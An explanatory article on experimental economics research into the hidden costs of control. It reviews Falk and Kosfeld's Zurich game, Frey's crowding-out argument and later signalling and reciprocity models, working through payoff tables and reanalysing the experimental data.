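# The hidden costs of control: experiments on restriction, trust and reciprocity

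## What economic theory expects control to do

The hidden costs of control are what an employer loses when restricting employees' choices leads some of them to do less than they would have done freely. Anyone who depends on another person's effort, such as a client, a parent or a tax authority, can suffer the same loss. Economists study it mainly through laboratory games played for real money. In the best-known of these, from Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), most participants gave less after another player imposed a minimum on them. The practical question is whether such losses outweigh the gains from imposing a minimum on people who would otherwise have done very little.

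Researchers suspected that outside pressure can spoil goodwill long before these experiments. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would weaken the social values that led people to donate it. Around the same time, psychologists led by Edward Deci began running experiments in which rewards reduced people's interest in a task. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, a survey of this work, observe that researchers in the two fields ignored each other. Economists at first ignored both. Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, two leading economists, reviewed Titmuss's book and saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood. Economists now use the term crowding out for the weakening of voluntary motivation by an outside incentive or restriction.

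### The owner and the cleaner

Suppose the owner of a ten-room office pays a cleaner a fixed sum to clean it each evening. Economists call the owner the principal, because she depends on what someone else does, and the cleaner the agent, because he acts on her behalf. Each room he cleans properly benefits her but takes him time and effort, so she wants all ten done and he wants to earn his wage with as little work as possible. The principal-agent problem is that their interests conflict and she cannot watch everything he does.

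A contract would solve the owner's problem if it could list everything she wants and she could check each item. The wage and the hour of arrival are easy to write down, but "clean thoroughly" would mean little to a judge, and inspecting every skirting board would take up the owner's evening. The contract is therefore incomplete, meaning that it leaves a good part of the work to the cleaner's discretion. The owner can still fix the part that is easy to verify, for instance by insisting that he clean the three rooms that clients see. Control is a restriction of this sort on the choices of the agent, here the cleaner, and it usually sets a minimum level of effort. Monitoring means observing or checking what the agent does, perhaps with a penalty attached, while leaving the choice to him.

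Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2015), in *Social Distance and Control Aversion*, ran a game whose payoffs fit the example well. The agent chooses an effort level from 1 to 10, and beforehand the principal may rule out level 1, or levels 1 and 2. If each level stands for a number of rooms, the payoffs in points are these:

| Rooms cleaned | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
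| Cleaner | 99 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 75 | 65 | 51 | 35 |
| Owner | 1 | 16 | 29 | 41 | 53 | 64 | 75 | 82 | 87 | 90 |
| Together | 100 | 114 | 125 | 134 | 142 | 147 | 150 | 147 | 138 | 125 |

The first few rooms take the cleaner almost no effort and help the owner a great deal, while the last few exhaust him and add little. Cleaning seven rooms produces the largest combined gain and splits it equally between the cleaner and the owner.

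### Why a minimum should never do harm

A cleaner who cares only about his own points cleans one room, because every further room lowers his payoff. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* applies the same reasoning to the gift exchange game, in which an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work. A worker who maximises his own payoff gives the lowest effort possible.

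The owner can predict this, so with no minimum she expects one room and 1 point. A minimum of two rooms brings her 16 points and a minimum of three brings her 29. If imposing a minimum costs her nothing, she should always impose the highest one she can. The disciplining effect of control is the extra effort it obtains from agents who would otherwise have done less than the minimum. Here, a minimum of three rooms adds two rooms, worth 28 points to her.

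The advice stays the same if the cleaner cares somewhat about fairness, as most people do. Suppose he dislikes being better off than the owner, which economists call inequality aversion, and values an outcome at his own points minus some fraction β of the gap between his points and the owner's. Cleaning a fifth room loses him 4 points and narrows the gap by 16, which is worth it if β is above 0.25. Cleaning a sixth loses him another 6 points and narrows the gap by 17, which is worth it only if β is above about 0.35. With a β of 0.3, he stops at five.

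Now the owner demands at least three rooms. The cleaner can still choose five, with the same points and the same gap as before, so he still cleans five. A cleaner with weaker scruples (a β of 0.1) would have stopped at two, and the minimum raises that to three. So control makes some agents do more and has no effect on the others.

The argument does not depend on the particular formula. It applies to selfish, fair-minded and generous agents, so long as they rank outcomes by who ends up with what. Taking away options that a person would have passed over anyway gives him no reason to choose differently among the rest. If a cleaner who would have done five rooms does only three when the owner demands at least three, he is responding to something besides the final shares, perhaps how she treated him or what she seems to think of him. A low minimum is therefore a clear test. Fines and bonuses also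 change the payoffs, which makes any reaction to them harder to interpret.

### Frey's two effects

The economist Bruno Frey gave an early account of how one form of control, monitoring, could backfire. In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, Frey (1993) argued that closer monitoring both disciplines and discourages agents. It discourages them when they have a psychological contract with the principal, an unwritten understanding about how each will treat the other. The agent then takes extra monitoring as a sign of distrust and works less. Frey argued that the net effect depends on how personal the relationship is. Between people who know each other, the discouragement, or crowding out, should outweigh the discipline. The disciplining effect should be stronger in an abstract relationship, such as a competitive market, because there is little goodwill to lose.

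Frey and Jegen put the two effects into a small model that covers restrictions and rewards as well as monitoring. The agent picks the performance *P* that maximises his benefits *B* minus his costs *C*, and both depend on *E*, the strength of the principal's intervention. At his best choice the marginal benefit of performing equals the marginal cost. Differentiating that condition shows how his performance moves when the principal intervenes more:

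$$\frac{dP^*}{dE} = \frac{B_{PE} - C_{PE}}{C_{PP} - B_{PP}}$$

The subscripts mark derivatives. The denominator is positive because further effort brings diminishing benefits at increasing cost, so the sign of the effect depends on the numerator. The disciplining effect makes *C<sub>PE</sub>* negative, because intervention raises the cost of shirking relative to performing. When intervention takes away some of the satisfaction of performing, *B<sub>PE</sub>* is negative, which is called crowding out. Standard agency theory sets *B<sub>PE</sub>* at zero, so it firmly predicts that intervention raises performance. Frey and Jegen also allow *B<sub>PE</sub>* to be positive when the agent experiences the intervention as support.

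Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer use a version that can be applied to the table above. Their agent gets a non-monetary reward for each unit of effort in addition to his points, and control may shrink that reward. Suppose the cleaner's satisfaction is worth 5 points a room. Left alone, he does five rooms, because the fifth costs him 4 points and the sixth would cost 6. Now suppose a minimum of three rooms halves his satisfaction to 2.5. The fourth room costs 3 points, so he stops at three, and the owner's payoff falls from 53 to 29. Those 24 points are a hidden cost of control. With a purely selfish cleaner, the same minimum raises her payoff by 28. If she faces a mixture of the two types, control raises her average payoff unless more than about 54% of cleaners are the resentful type. The 5 and the 2.5 are invented, but the example shows that hidden costs alone don't make control a mistake, because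 the principal's payoff depends on the net effect.

Frey also supposed that control is more likely to reduce effort when the relationship between the two parties is personal. Early support came from Harry Barkema's study of 116 managers in Dutch firms in 1985, which Frey and Jegen summarise. More regular and more formal evaluation was associated with longer working hours when a parent company supervised the managers, and with shorter hours when their own chief executive did. There was no significant relation when a board of directors supervised them. This pattern closely matches Frey's prediction, but it is weak evidence of cause. Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, point out that the evaluation procedures had no direct connection with the amount of effort supplied. Chief executives may also have checked harder on managers who were already working less.

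Dickinson and Villeval therefore created the contrast in a laboratory. The principal chose the probability of an audit, from 0 to 100%, and the agent then performed a real task in which working faster reduced his points. He earned 100 points if he reached the desired output or escaped an audit, and 60 if an audit found his output somewhat short. Reaching the desired output took about 20 points off his earnings on average. A selfish agent should therefore reach it only if the audit probability is at least 50%, because the expected loss from falling short (the probability times 40 points) is then at least 20 points. Some agents worked for a succession of anonymous principals, while others kept the same principal throughout, after the two had introduced themselves.

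Most agents responded to discipline in both settings. Crowding out appeared only when the principal and agent had met, the principal's earnings rose with the agent's output, and the principal monitored more than the selfish calculation required. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer fairly object that people who keep the same partner also have reputations to protect, so closeness was not the only difference. Their own experiment drew students from one pool and compared those in a laboratory, who had seen each other on the way in, with those taking part over the internet. Control aversion, the tendency to choose lower effort when restricted than when left free, was stronger in the laboratory, but the benefits of control exceeded the hidden costs in both places.

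Frey was probably right about the direction of closeness's effect. His stronger claim, that crowding out dominates in personal relationships, did not hold in either experiment, though briefly seeing a stranger in a waiting room is a weak substitute for working for the same person for ten years.

### When distrust confirms itself

If agents take restrictions as distrust and respond by doing less, a suspicious principal may cause the behaviour she feared. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made a similar but more general claim in a German book of 1968, now the first half of *Trust and Power* (2017). He treated trust as a way of acting when the future is too complex to calculate, and held that distrust tends to provoke reactions that reinforce it. In 1996 the management scholars Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran used the idea to criticise transaction cost economics, a theory that explains firms largely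 as ways to contain opportunism. They argued that managers who design a firm on the assumption that employees are opportunists end up with opportunistic employees. In 2005 Ghoshal extended the criticism to much of what business schools teach.

Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, objected that there are important limits on a false theory's power to make itself true. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, defended the idea that a theory can make itself true but attached conditions, among them that people must know of the theory and be able to make choices in line with it.

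That quarrel is about ideas that spread through business schools and firms over decades, which no laboratory can reproduce. The narrower claim about one principal and one agent can be tested, but it is easy to test badly. Finding that workers shirk in a firm that monitors them closely doesn't show that monitoring causes shirking, because the shirking may have come first. To support the claim, an experiment must show that the same agent behaves worse because the principal distrusted him. It must compare what he does under the restriction with what he would have done without it, keeping the task and the pay the same. It must also give some reason to think that he is reacting to the principal's distrust and not merely to having fewer options, since a minimum set by a computer or by law would limit his options just as much.

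The office owner cannot make the comparison from her own experience. Once she demands three rooms, the selfish cleaner and the one who would have done five both clean three, so both look to her like people who needed a minimum.

### How the experiments work

Economic experiments simplify the relationship between principal and agent so that few explanations for their behavior remain. The participants, usually students, earn money according to their choices, so acting on goodwill or resentment costs them money. Effort is often a number that the agent picks from a table like the one above. Dickinson and Villeval preferred a real task because people may also care about the work itself, but with a real task the experimenter no longer knows exactly how burdensome each person finds the effort.

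Participants do not learn who their partner is, so agents need not fear meeting an angry principal afterwards. Each pair normally plays only once, so a selfish agent gains nothing by building a reputation for diligence. Experimenters who want participants to gain experience over several rounds have to rearrange the pairs carefully. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer matched participants so that no one's earlier choices could have influenced a later partner, even indirectly through other players. The instructions also usually use neutral terms, such as "participant A" and "participant B" instead of "boss" and "worker", so that people do not import their feelings about real bosses or guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

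These precautions make any effort above the minimum hard to explain by self-interest. They also create the kind of abstract relationship in which, according to Frey's argument, control should do the least damage. Hidden costs found under these conditions are therefore more striking, and a failure to find them is weaker evidence that they are absent from workplaces where people know each other well.

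In a single round the principal either sets the minimum or does not, so the experimenter cannot see the same agent both restricted and free. Many experimenters solve this with the strategy method. Before learning the principal's decision, the agent states how much he will do if she restricts him and how much if she leaves him free, and the computer carries out the answer that fits her decision. Since either answer may count, he has reason to take both seriously, and the difference between them measures his control aversion directly. However, he is responding to a move he has only imagined, and may react less strongly than if it had just happened to him. Seeing the two cases side by side may also suggest to him that his answers ought to differ. Letting agents learn the principal's decision first avoids both problems, but each agent then reveals only one of his two choices, so the experimenter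 has to compare different people.

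## The Falk and Kosfeld experiment

Falk and Kosfeld designed their 2006 experiment to make the comparison the office owner cannot. In it, 804 students in Zurich played several versions of a single game. Falk and Kosfeld used the strategy method with most of the agents.

### The game

The agent begins with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses a number *x*, which stands for his effort. He gives up *x* points and the principal receives 2*x*, which leaves him with 120 − *x*. If he chooses 0, he finishes with 120 points and she finishes with none. If he chooses 40, each finishes with 80.

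Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to let him pick any whole number from 0 to 120 or to impose a minimum, at no cost to herself. The experimenters fixed the minimum at 5, 10 or 20, depending on the group, so the principal could not choose its size.

As with the cleaner, neither selfishness nor inequality aversion in the agent gives the principal a reason not to restrict him. A selfish agent gives 0 when free and exactly the minimum when restricted. An inequality-averse agent starts 120 points ahead, and each point he gives costs him 1 and narrows the gap by 3. If the weight β he puts on the gap is above one third, he gives 40 whether or not he is restricted, since all three minimums are lower. If β is below one third, he behaves like the selfish agent.

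The version with a minimum of 10 had 72 principals and 72 agents. Sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and participants earned 24 Swiss francs on average (about $19 at the time). The instructions did not mention trust or distrust. An earlier paper on this version, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) in *Distrust*, lists both choices of every agent, so the results can be reanalyzed agent by agent.

### How much the agents gave

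| Minimum | Average effort when restricted | Average effort when free | Agents who gave less when restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 64% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 57% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 42% |

Agents who were free to choose how much to give gave roughly 25 points in all three groups, although a selfish agent would have given nothing. Agents required to give at least 5 points gave half as much. Since the principal received double what the agent gave, imposing a minimum reduced her earnings by about 26 points when the minimum was 5, 11 points when it was 10 and less than 3 points when it was 20.

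Control may not have caused a net loss of effort at the minimum of 20. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, calculated 95% confidence intervals from Falk and Kosfeld's data. The interval for the effort lost to control is 8.5 to 17.4 points for the minimum of 5, and 2.8 to 8.2 for the minimum of 10. For the minimum of 20, it runs from a loss of 5.7 to a gain of 3.1.

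Falk and Kosfeld call the effect of control on the principal's payoff nonmonotonic, meaning that it changes direction as control gets tighter. A principal who set no minimum earned around 50 points. She earned 24 with a minimum of 5, 35 with a minimum of 10, and 51 with a minimum of 20.

The averages don't show how much agents differed. Of the 72 agents who faced a minimum of 10 points, 18 gave more when restricted. Thirteen of these were plainly selfish, giving 0 when free and the minimum when restricted (one gave a point more). Another 13 agents gave the same in both cases, most often 10 or 40. The remaining 41 gave less when restricted. Of the 17 agents who chose the equal split of 40 when free, only four still chose it under the minimum.

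Those 41 control-averse agents did not all react strongly. Four of them held back only 2 points, which could be little more than a gesture, while five went from 40 down to 10. Most agents were control-averse, as Falk and Kosfeld report, but the 17 with the largest cuts, just under a quarter of all agents, account for two thirds of the effort that control-averse agents withdrew.

### Splitting the gain from control

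The principal's gain from control is 2(*x<sub>C</sub>* − *x<sub>NC</sub>*), where *x<sub>C</sub>* is what the agent gives when she controls him and *x<sub>NC</sub>* what he gives when she doesn't. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, divide this into a direct effect, which lifts the agent to the minimum *m*, and an indirect effect, which covers anything else he does in response:

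$$2(x_C - x_{NC}) = \underbrace{2\max(m - x_{NC},\,0)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{2\,\bigl(x_C - \max(m,\,x_{NC})\bigr)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct part is the disciplining effect, measured in the principal's points. It is zero for an agent who would have met the minimum anyway. The indirect part compares what the agent actually gives under control with what he would give if the minimum only stopped him from going lower. If he actually gives less, the indirect part is negative and the principal bears a hidden cost.

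With a minimum of 10, a selfish agent gives 0 when free and 10 when restricted. The direct part is 2 × 10 = 20 and the indirect part is 2 × (10 − 10) = 0, so control earns the principal 20 points. For each of the four agents who gave 30 when free and 10 when restricted, the direct part is 0 because he would have met the minimum anyway. The indirect part is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40, which cancels the principal's gain from two selfish agents.

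The average result follows from how many agents there were of each kind. The 25% who gave more under the minimum went from 1.9 to 11.1 points on average. The 57% who gave less went from 32.3 to 18.7. The other 18% did not change and drop out of the sum:

$$0.25 \times (11.1 - 1.9) + 0.57 \times (18.7 - 32.3) \approx -5.5$$

Applying the split to all 72 pairs of choices gives a direct gain of 4.0 points for the average principal and an indirect loss of 14.9. Her net loss is 10.9 points out of the 46.0 that she would have earned without control, or 24%. (The 2004 paper puts her loss at 31%, but that is how much more agents gave when free than when restricted.)

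The direct gain was small because only 17 of the 72 agents would have given less than 10, and the minimum could raise what each of them gave by at most 10. The control-averse agents had much more to withdraw, and the principal's loss from each of them was about one and a half times her gain from an agent who gave more under control. Control would therefore have broken even if the agents who gave more had outnumbered the control-averse by one and a half to one, but in Zurich there were less than half as many of them. A different group of students could easily reverse the result even if they resented control just as much. When Schnedler and Vadovic ran the same game in Mannheim, the direct gain was 8.3 points and the indirect loss 6.9, so control produced a small net gain.

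### Why a higher minimum makes control pay

A higher minimum gets more from agents who would have given little. It also limits how far a resentful agent can reduce their transfer. Someone who gives 30 points when no minimum is set can reduce that by 25 under a minimum of 5, but by only 10 under a minimum of 20.

The balance between the gains and losses from control shifts quickly as the minimum rises. The table shows this using the free choices of the 72 agents in the group with a minimum of 10. For each minimum, it gives what a principal facing these agents would gain directly, on average, and what she would lose if everyone who would have given more gave only the minimum.

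| Minimum | Direct gain | Largest possible indirect loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 16.9 |

The direct gain grows faster than the minimum, because a minimum of 20 also raises the amount given by agents who would have given 10 or 15, while the largest possible indirect loss shrinks by more than half. With a minimum of 10, the actual indirect loss was 14.9, about half the largest possible.

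The share of agents who reacted negatively to control fell from 64% to 57% to 42% as the minimum rose from 5 to 10 to 20, probably because fewer agents were able to cut their effort, not because they minded a high minimum less. An agent can give less under control only if he would otherwise have given more than the minimum. In the group with a minimum of 10, 79% of agents gave more than 5 when not controlled, 68% gave more than 10 and 47% gave more than 20. If the other two groups were similar, at least four fifths of the agents who could cut their effort did so at every minimum. Resentment therefore seems to have been about as common at 20 as at 5.

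A high enough minimum always benefits the principal in this game, because agents cannot give less than the minimum. If free agents give 23 on average, any minimum above 23 brings her more than leaving them alone, however angry they are. In their 2004 paper, Falk and Kosfeld guessed that control would probably benefit the principal with a minimum of 20 or 40. They were a little optimistic about 20, which left her about as well off as no minimum. A minimum of 40 would leave her better off with the agents they had, since only three of the 72 gave more than that when free.

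That guarantee holds only if *x* covers everything the principal cares about. Unlike the agents in Zurich, an employee who resents a strict minimum on one part of his job can neglect the parts his contract leaves open, or quit.

### A minimum that nobody chose

The agents may have been responding to the narrower range of options and not to the principal. An agent who can choose from 0 to 120 might regard 20 as a modest gift, while one who must give at least 10 might take 10 as the normal amount. To check this, Falk and Kosfeld gave a separate group of 36 agents a minimum of 10 set by the rules, so their principals had no decision to make. These agents had the same options, at the same cost, as agents whose principals had restricted them.

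Agents who faced a minimum of 10 that the principal had not chosen gave 28.7 points on average, compared with 17.5 when the principal had chosen it. Only a quarter of them gave exactly 10, compared with 53% when the principal had chosen the minimum. The difference is statistically significant, so a minimum of 10 did not by itself make people stingy.

The comparison also counts against the explanation that agents give to show their generosity and lose interest once the first 10 points are compulsory. If that were the reason, it would make no difference where the compulsion came from.

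Burdin and colleagues see a gap in this argument. Agents who face a minimum from the outset never had the wider range of options, and people may object to losing a freedom even if they don't mind never having had it. To test this, they ran a version at the University of Massachusetts in which a third participant, who received a flat $5, decided whether to impose the minimum of 10. The agents could now lose their freedom without the principal having done anything. Only two of 53 agents gave less when the third party restricted them, compared with 16 of 38 when the principal did. This is good evidence that agents in this game care about who restricts them and not about autonomy as such.

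Falk and Kosfeld ran two further versions of the game. In the first, agents learned the principal's decision before choosing how much to give. Restricted agents again gave less than unrestricted ones, so the strategy method did not create the effect.

In the other version the principal also paid the agent a wage, which brings the game closer to employment and to the earlier experiments on gift exchange. Here the net loss from control was small and appeared only at higher wages. One likely reason is that agents on a low wage offer little voluntarily, so a minimum makes many of them give more and there is little goodwill to lose. This is an important limit on the main result, because the principal in the basic game, unlike most employers, has nothing to offer and depends entirely on the agent's generosity.

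### What agents took control to mean

After the game, Falk and Kosfeld asked the agents whether they agreed that a principal who imposed the minimum was signalling distrust. In the group with a minimum of 10, 86% agreed or fully agreed. Among the control-averse agents, 93% (38 out of 41) did.

The question itself suggested the word "distrust" to the agents, as Falk and Kosfeld admit. The answers also separate the two groups less well than one might expect. If 86% of all agents agreed, about 24 of the 31 who were not control-averse must have agreed too. They perceived distrust but gave at least as much as before, so perceiving distrust evidently isn't enough to cause a negative reaction, though it may be necessary.

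For the 2006 article, Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about control. Most of those who reacted negatively described it as a signal of distrust and a limit on their autonomy. Answers to a separate questionnaire about imagined workplaces were similar. These self-reported motives warrant some caution because agents complained of lost autonomy even though, according to the other evidence, a loss of autonomy alone changed very little in the game.

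Agents might also have been reacting to what control revealed about the principal. A principal who expects the agent to act as she would, and who would give nothing in his place, has good reason to impose a minimum. The agent may then give less because he thinks the principal is selfish, not because he feels insulted. Falk and Kosfeld reply that a generous principal might also impose a minimum, for fear of meeting a selfish agent. That makes the agent's inference uncertain, but he may still draw it, and nothing in the experiment rules this out.

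### Did distrust fulfil itself?

Most principals chose not to control the agent. When the minimum was 10, 51 of the 72 left the agent free, giving up a guaranteed 20 points. The 21 who imposed the minimum expected 19.4 points of effort on average, and more than half of them expected exactly 10. The principals who left the agent free expected 25.7. Both groups were nearly right, since agents gave 17.5 when restricted and 23.0 when free.

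Falk and Kosfeld present this as support for Luhmann's idea that distrust confirms itself. They illustrate it with a story from David Packard, who worked for General Electric in the late 1930s before he helped found Hewlett-Packard. According to Packard, General Electric guarded its tools and parts so zealously that many employees set out to justify the distrust by stealing them. At Hewlett-Packard he kept the storerooms open. Unlike the experiment, the story doesn't show whether the control or the misconduct came first.

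Distrust might be self-fulfilling because control makes agents behave worse than they otherwise would, and trust might be self-fulfilling because it makes them behave better. The agents whose minimum came from the rules provide a baseline, because no principal had trusted or distrusted them. These agents could not give less than 10, so a fair comparison counts every free choice below 10 as 10. Free agents then averaged 25.0, compared with 28.7 for the baseline. Trusted agents therefore gave no more than the baseline agents, while agents restricted by their principal gave 11 points less than the baseline.

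Two unusually generous agents, who gave 70 and 119, raise the baseline average. Without them, and without the one agent in the main group who gave around 100, the averages are 24.8 for the neutral agents, 23.9 for the trusted ones and 16.4 for the restricted ones. These exclusions don't change the conclusion that agents in Zurich punished control but gave no more when trusted than they were inclined to give anyway.

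Burdin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their third-party version of the experiment. Restricted agents gave about the same whether the principal or the third party had imposed the minimum (17.5 and 18.0). Unrestricted agents gave 21.2 when the principal had chosen not to impose a minimum and 12.9 when the third party had made that choice. If a third party's decision is the neutral baseline, agents were rewarding the principal's trust rather than punishing her control.

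The disagreement is about which baseline is right. In Massachusetts, the difference between the averages without a restriction was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), but the averages under restriction were nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with punishment. On the other hand, a minimum that nobody chose is a more natural neutral case than a stranger's decision whether to impose one. Punishment is the better explanation of the Zurich results, but people may not react to control that way everywhere.

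The principals' accurate predictions are less impressive than they look, because suspicious and trusting principals were predicting behaviour in different situations, with and without control. Each agent committed to a response to each possible decision before knowing which one the principal had made, so both groups of principals faced the same mix of agents.

Imposing the minimum would be justified if the principal believed the agent would otherwise give less than 10. Only 24% of agents gave less than 10 when free, and imposing the minimum could not change what the rest would have given freely. But principals who imposed it could not see what their agents would have given without it, nor would the office owner be able to. Under the minimum, 38 of the 72 agents gave exactly 10. Half of these would have given more when free, an average of 28 points.

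Suspicious principals were also more sure of their predictions, rating their certainty at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those who trusted. This is partly reasonable, because a minimum narrows the range of possible outcomes. But the principals all gave their predictions after making their decisions and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

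Falk and Kosfeld suggest that whole firms could settle into either trust or distrust, and that distrust would be more stable. Managers who control their employees would rarely be surprised, while those who trust them would sometimes be disappointed. In the experiment, 39% of the trusting principals expected the equal split of 40, but only 24% of free agents gave it. Some disappointed managers might then turn to control, and would no longer see how employees behave when free. This could plausibly explain how a mistaken policy lasts, but it concerns people who deal with each other repeatedly, and the students in Zurich played only once.

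## Why people work less when they are restricted

A minimum of 10 points does not stop an agent from giving 40. If he gives less once the principal has imposed it, he must be responding to what he infers from her decision or to how he feels about being restricted. Economists have built several theories on this idea, which differ on when control should backfire. Each has to explain why agents in Zurich gave more under a minimum set by the rules than under one their principal had chosen, and why almost none in Massachusetts gave less when a third party imposed the minimum.

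### Control as bad news about other people

An agent who is unsure how much people in his position usually give may take his cue from the principal. *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs* (Sliwka, 2007) models this possibility. Some agents in the model are always selfish and some are always fair. Others are conformists, who behave fairly if they believe that most agents with fixed attitudes are fair, and selfishly if they don't. The principal knows how common fairness is, perhaps from employing people before, but the agent does not. If she restricts him, he may conclude that most people are selfish, and if he is a conformist, he will then behave selfishly too.

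The payoffs of the Zurich game can be used to work out when that conclusion would be correct. Suppose that 15 of every 100 agents are conformists. In a good population another 60 are fair and 25 are selfish, while in a bad one 20 are fair and 65 are selfish. Fair agents give 40 points whether or not they face a minimum of 10. Selfish agents give nothing when free and 10 when restricted. If conformists take freedom as a sign of a good population and control as a sign of a bad one, the principal's average payoffs are these:

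| Population | Agents left free | Minimum of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 56 |
| Bad | 28 | 32 |

In the good population, leaving agents free makes the conformists fair, so 75 of the 100 agents each give 40 points, worth 80 to the principal. Imposing the minimum gets 10 points out of each selfish agent but makes the conformists selfish too, so only 60 agents give 40. The principal therefore earns more by leaving them free. In the bad population, so many agents are selfish that she earns more by imposing the minimum. Principals who know which population they face therefore behave as the conformists expect. Trust is credible because a principal who knew that most agents were selfish would earn less by trusting them.

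More generally, let κ be the share of conformists and φ the share of fair agents among the rest. By leaving agents free, the principal gains 60 points on each conformist and loses 20 on each selfish agent. This pays if

$$60\kappa > 20(1-\kappa)(1-\varphi), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \kappa > \frac{1-\varphi}{4-\varphi}$$

For the two populations above, conformists can learn something from the principal's choice only if they make up between 9% and 20% of agents. If there were fewer, even the principal in the good population would impose the minimum. If there were more, the principal in the bad population would pass herself off as an optimist by leaving agents free, so conformists would have no reason to believe her.

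That upper limit on the share of conformists is hard to reconcile with Falk and Kosfeld's results. In the model only conformists give less when restricted, but in Zurich 57% of agents did. The limit would be 25% even if none of the other agents were fair. It rises only to about 42% if conformists cut their effort by 13.6 points, the average cut in Zurich, instead of the 30 in the example. With more conformists than that, every well-informed principal would leave agents free, so imposing a minimum would be a sign of bad judgement, not of superior knowledge.

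It is also unclear whether the principals knew anything the agents didn't. They were students with no more experience of the game than the agents. Von Siemens (2011) points out in *Intention-Based Reciprocity and the Hidden Costs of Control* that a principal can only signal information the agent lacks. Sliwka replies that the model still works if the principal and the agent have different but equally reliable information. The agent then treats the principal's pessimism as a second opinion about how people behave, which is a more plausible account of what happens in a laboratory.

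Danilov and Sliwka (2013), in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?*, tested the idea by giving some principals the knowledge that the model requires. In their main experiment, with 120 participants in Cologne, the principal chose between paying the agent a fixed wage of €5 and paying the €5 only if a project succeeded. The agent chose an effort from 0 to 100, which was also the percentage chance of success. Some principals first saw what ten agents in an earlier session had done. Their agents knew this but did not see the figures. Under the fixed wage, agents chose an average effort of 52.9 if the principal was informed and 35.4 if she was not. They apparently took an informed principal's trust as a sign that earlier agents had not abused such trust.

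Danilov and Sliwka ran Falk and Kosfeld's game with 157 agents and a minimum of 10, and the same information made almost no difference. They expected control to do more damage when principals were informed, because a principal who sets such a low minimum after seeing real choices has presumably seen many agents give less than 10. But control lowered average effort by 3.1 points when principals were informed and by 2.7 when they were not (p = 0.69 for the difference). From the spread of the agents' choices, the margin of error on that difference is just under 4 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a large one. Conformism probably matters when employers choose how to pay people, but it seems to explain little of the reaction to a minimum.

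In the model, control can also improve behaviour. If selfish employees dislike control enough to quit while fair ones stay, the remaining workforce is fairer, and conformists, who copy their colleagues, become fair too. Experiments that assign each agent to a principal cannot show this effect, because nobody can leave.

### A principal worth impressing

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008) assume that people want esteem and value it more from some people than from others. In their model, an agent who is controlled concludes that the principal is not worth impressing. In Sliwka's model, by contrast, a conformist who is controlled draws a conclusion about other people.

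An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in the Zurich game. Suppose an agent has to give 40 points to seem generous. Seeming generous is worth 45 points to him if he thinks the principal is generous herself, and 20 if he thinks she is selfish. When she leaves him free, he thinks she is generous, so he gives 40 because seeming generous is worth 45. When she imposes a minimum of 10, he thinks she is selfish. Seeming generous now takes only 30 points beyond the minimum, but it is worth only 20 to him, so he gives 10.

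The theory fits the results from Zurich and Massachusetts, since an agent learns nothing about the principal from a minimum that she did not choose. It also offers a reason why people work hard for employers who pay well unconditionally or believe in a mission. Sliwka doubts that it applies to these experiments, because the principal never finds out who the agent is. This doesn't rule the theory out, since the principal sees what she receives, and people may care what a stranger thinks of the anonymous sender. Still, esteem should matter more when the two can see each other. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found stronger control aversion in the laboratory than over the internet, but most of the other explanations would predict that too.

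### Why freedom might count as a kindness

Falk and Kosfeld noticed that formal theories of reciprocity have trouble explaining why an agent gives less when restricted, even though he seems to be repaying the principal for leaving him free or getting back at her for restricting him. These theories usually judge an action's kindness by the payoff the other person can expect from it. An agent who gives 40 points when free and 10 when restricted keeps 80 in the first case and 110 in the second. By that standard, the principal was unkind to leave him free, so he has nothing to repay.

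Von Siemens solves the puzzle by assuming that the principal doesn't know whether her agent is selfish or reciprocal. A selfish agent keeps 120 points when free and 110 when restricted, so he gains from being left free. If enough agents are selfish and don't repay the favour, leaving agents free is kind on average. A reciprocal agent can then see that the principal meant well, even though he will end up with less money than if she had restricted him.

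He measures kindness on a scale from −½ to ½. Freedom scores ½ when the agent is selfish and −½ when he is reciprocal. If λ is the share of reciprocal agents, its average kindness is

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\cdot\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda$$

The principal's kindness is ½ − λ, where λ is the share of agents who are reciprocal, so it is positive only if fewer than half of them are. A reciprocal agent's utility is his own payoff plus the product of the principal's kindness, his own kindness and a weight η for how much he cares about reciprocity. If 40 is the most he can give, giving 40 instead of nothing costs him 40 points and raises his own kindness from −½ to ½. He does it if η(½ − λ) is greater than 40. This means η has to exceed 200 when 30% of agents are reciprocal and 800 when 45% are, because the principal's kindness falls as reciprocity becomes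 more common.

This limit is hard to reconcile with a majority of control-averse agents in Zurich. Von Siemens notes that it depends on how one measures kindness, and that another measure might allow a majority. But with the Zurich payoffs, one natural alternative makes the conflict worse. If agents compare the average number of points that people keep, freedom is kind only when 80λ + 120(1 − λ) is greater than 110, which requires λ to be below a quarter. The agents in Zurich actually kept 97.0 points on average when free and 102.5 when restricted, so in terms of money the principals who imposed the minimum were kinder.

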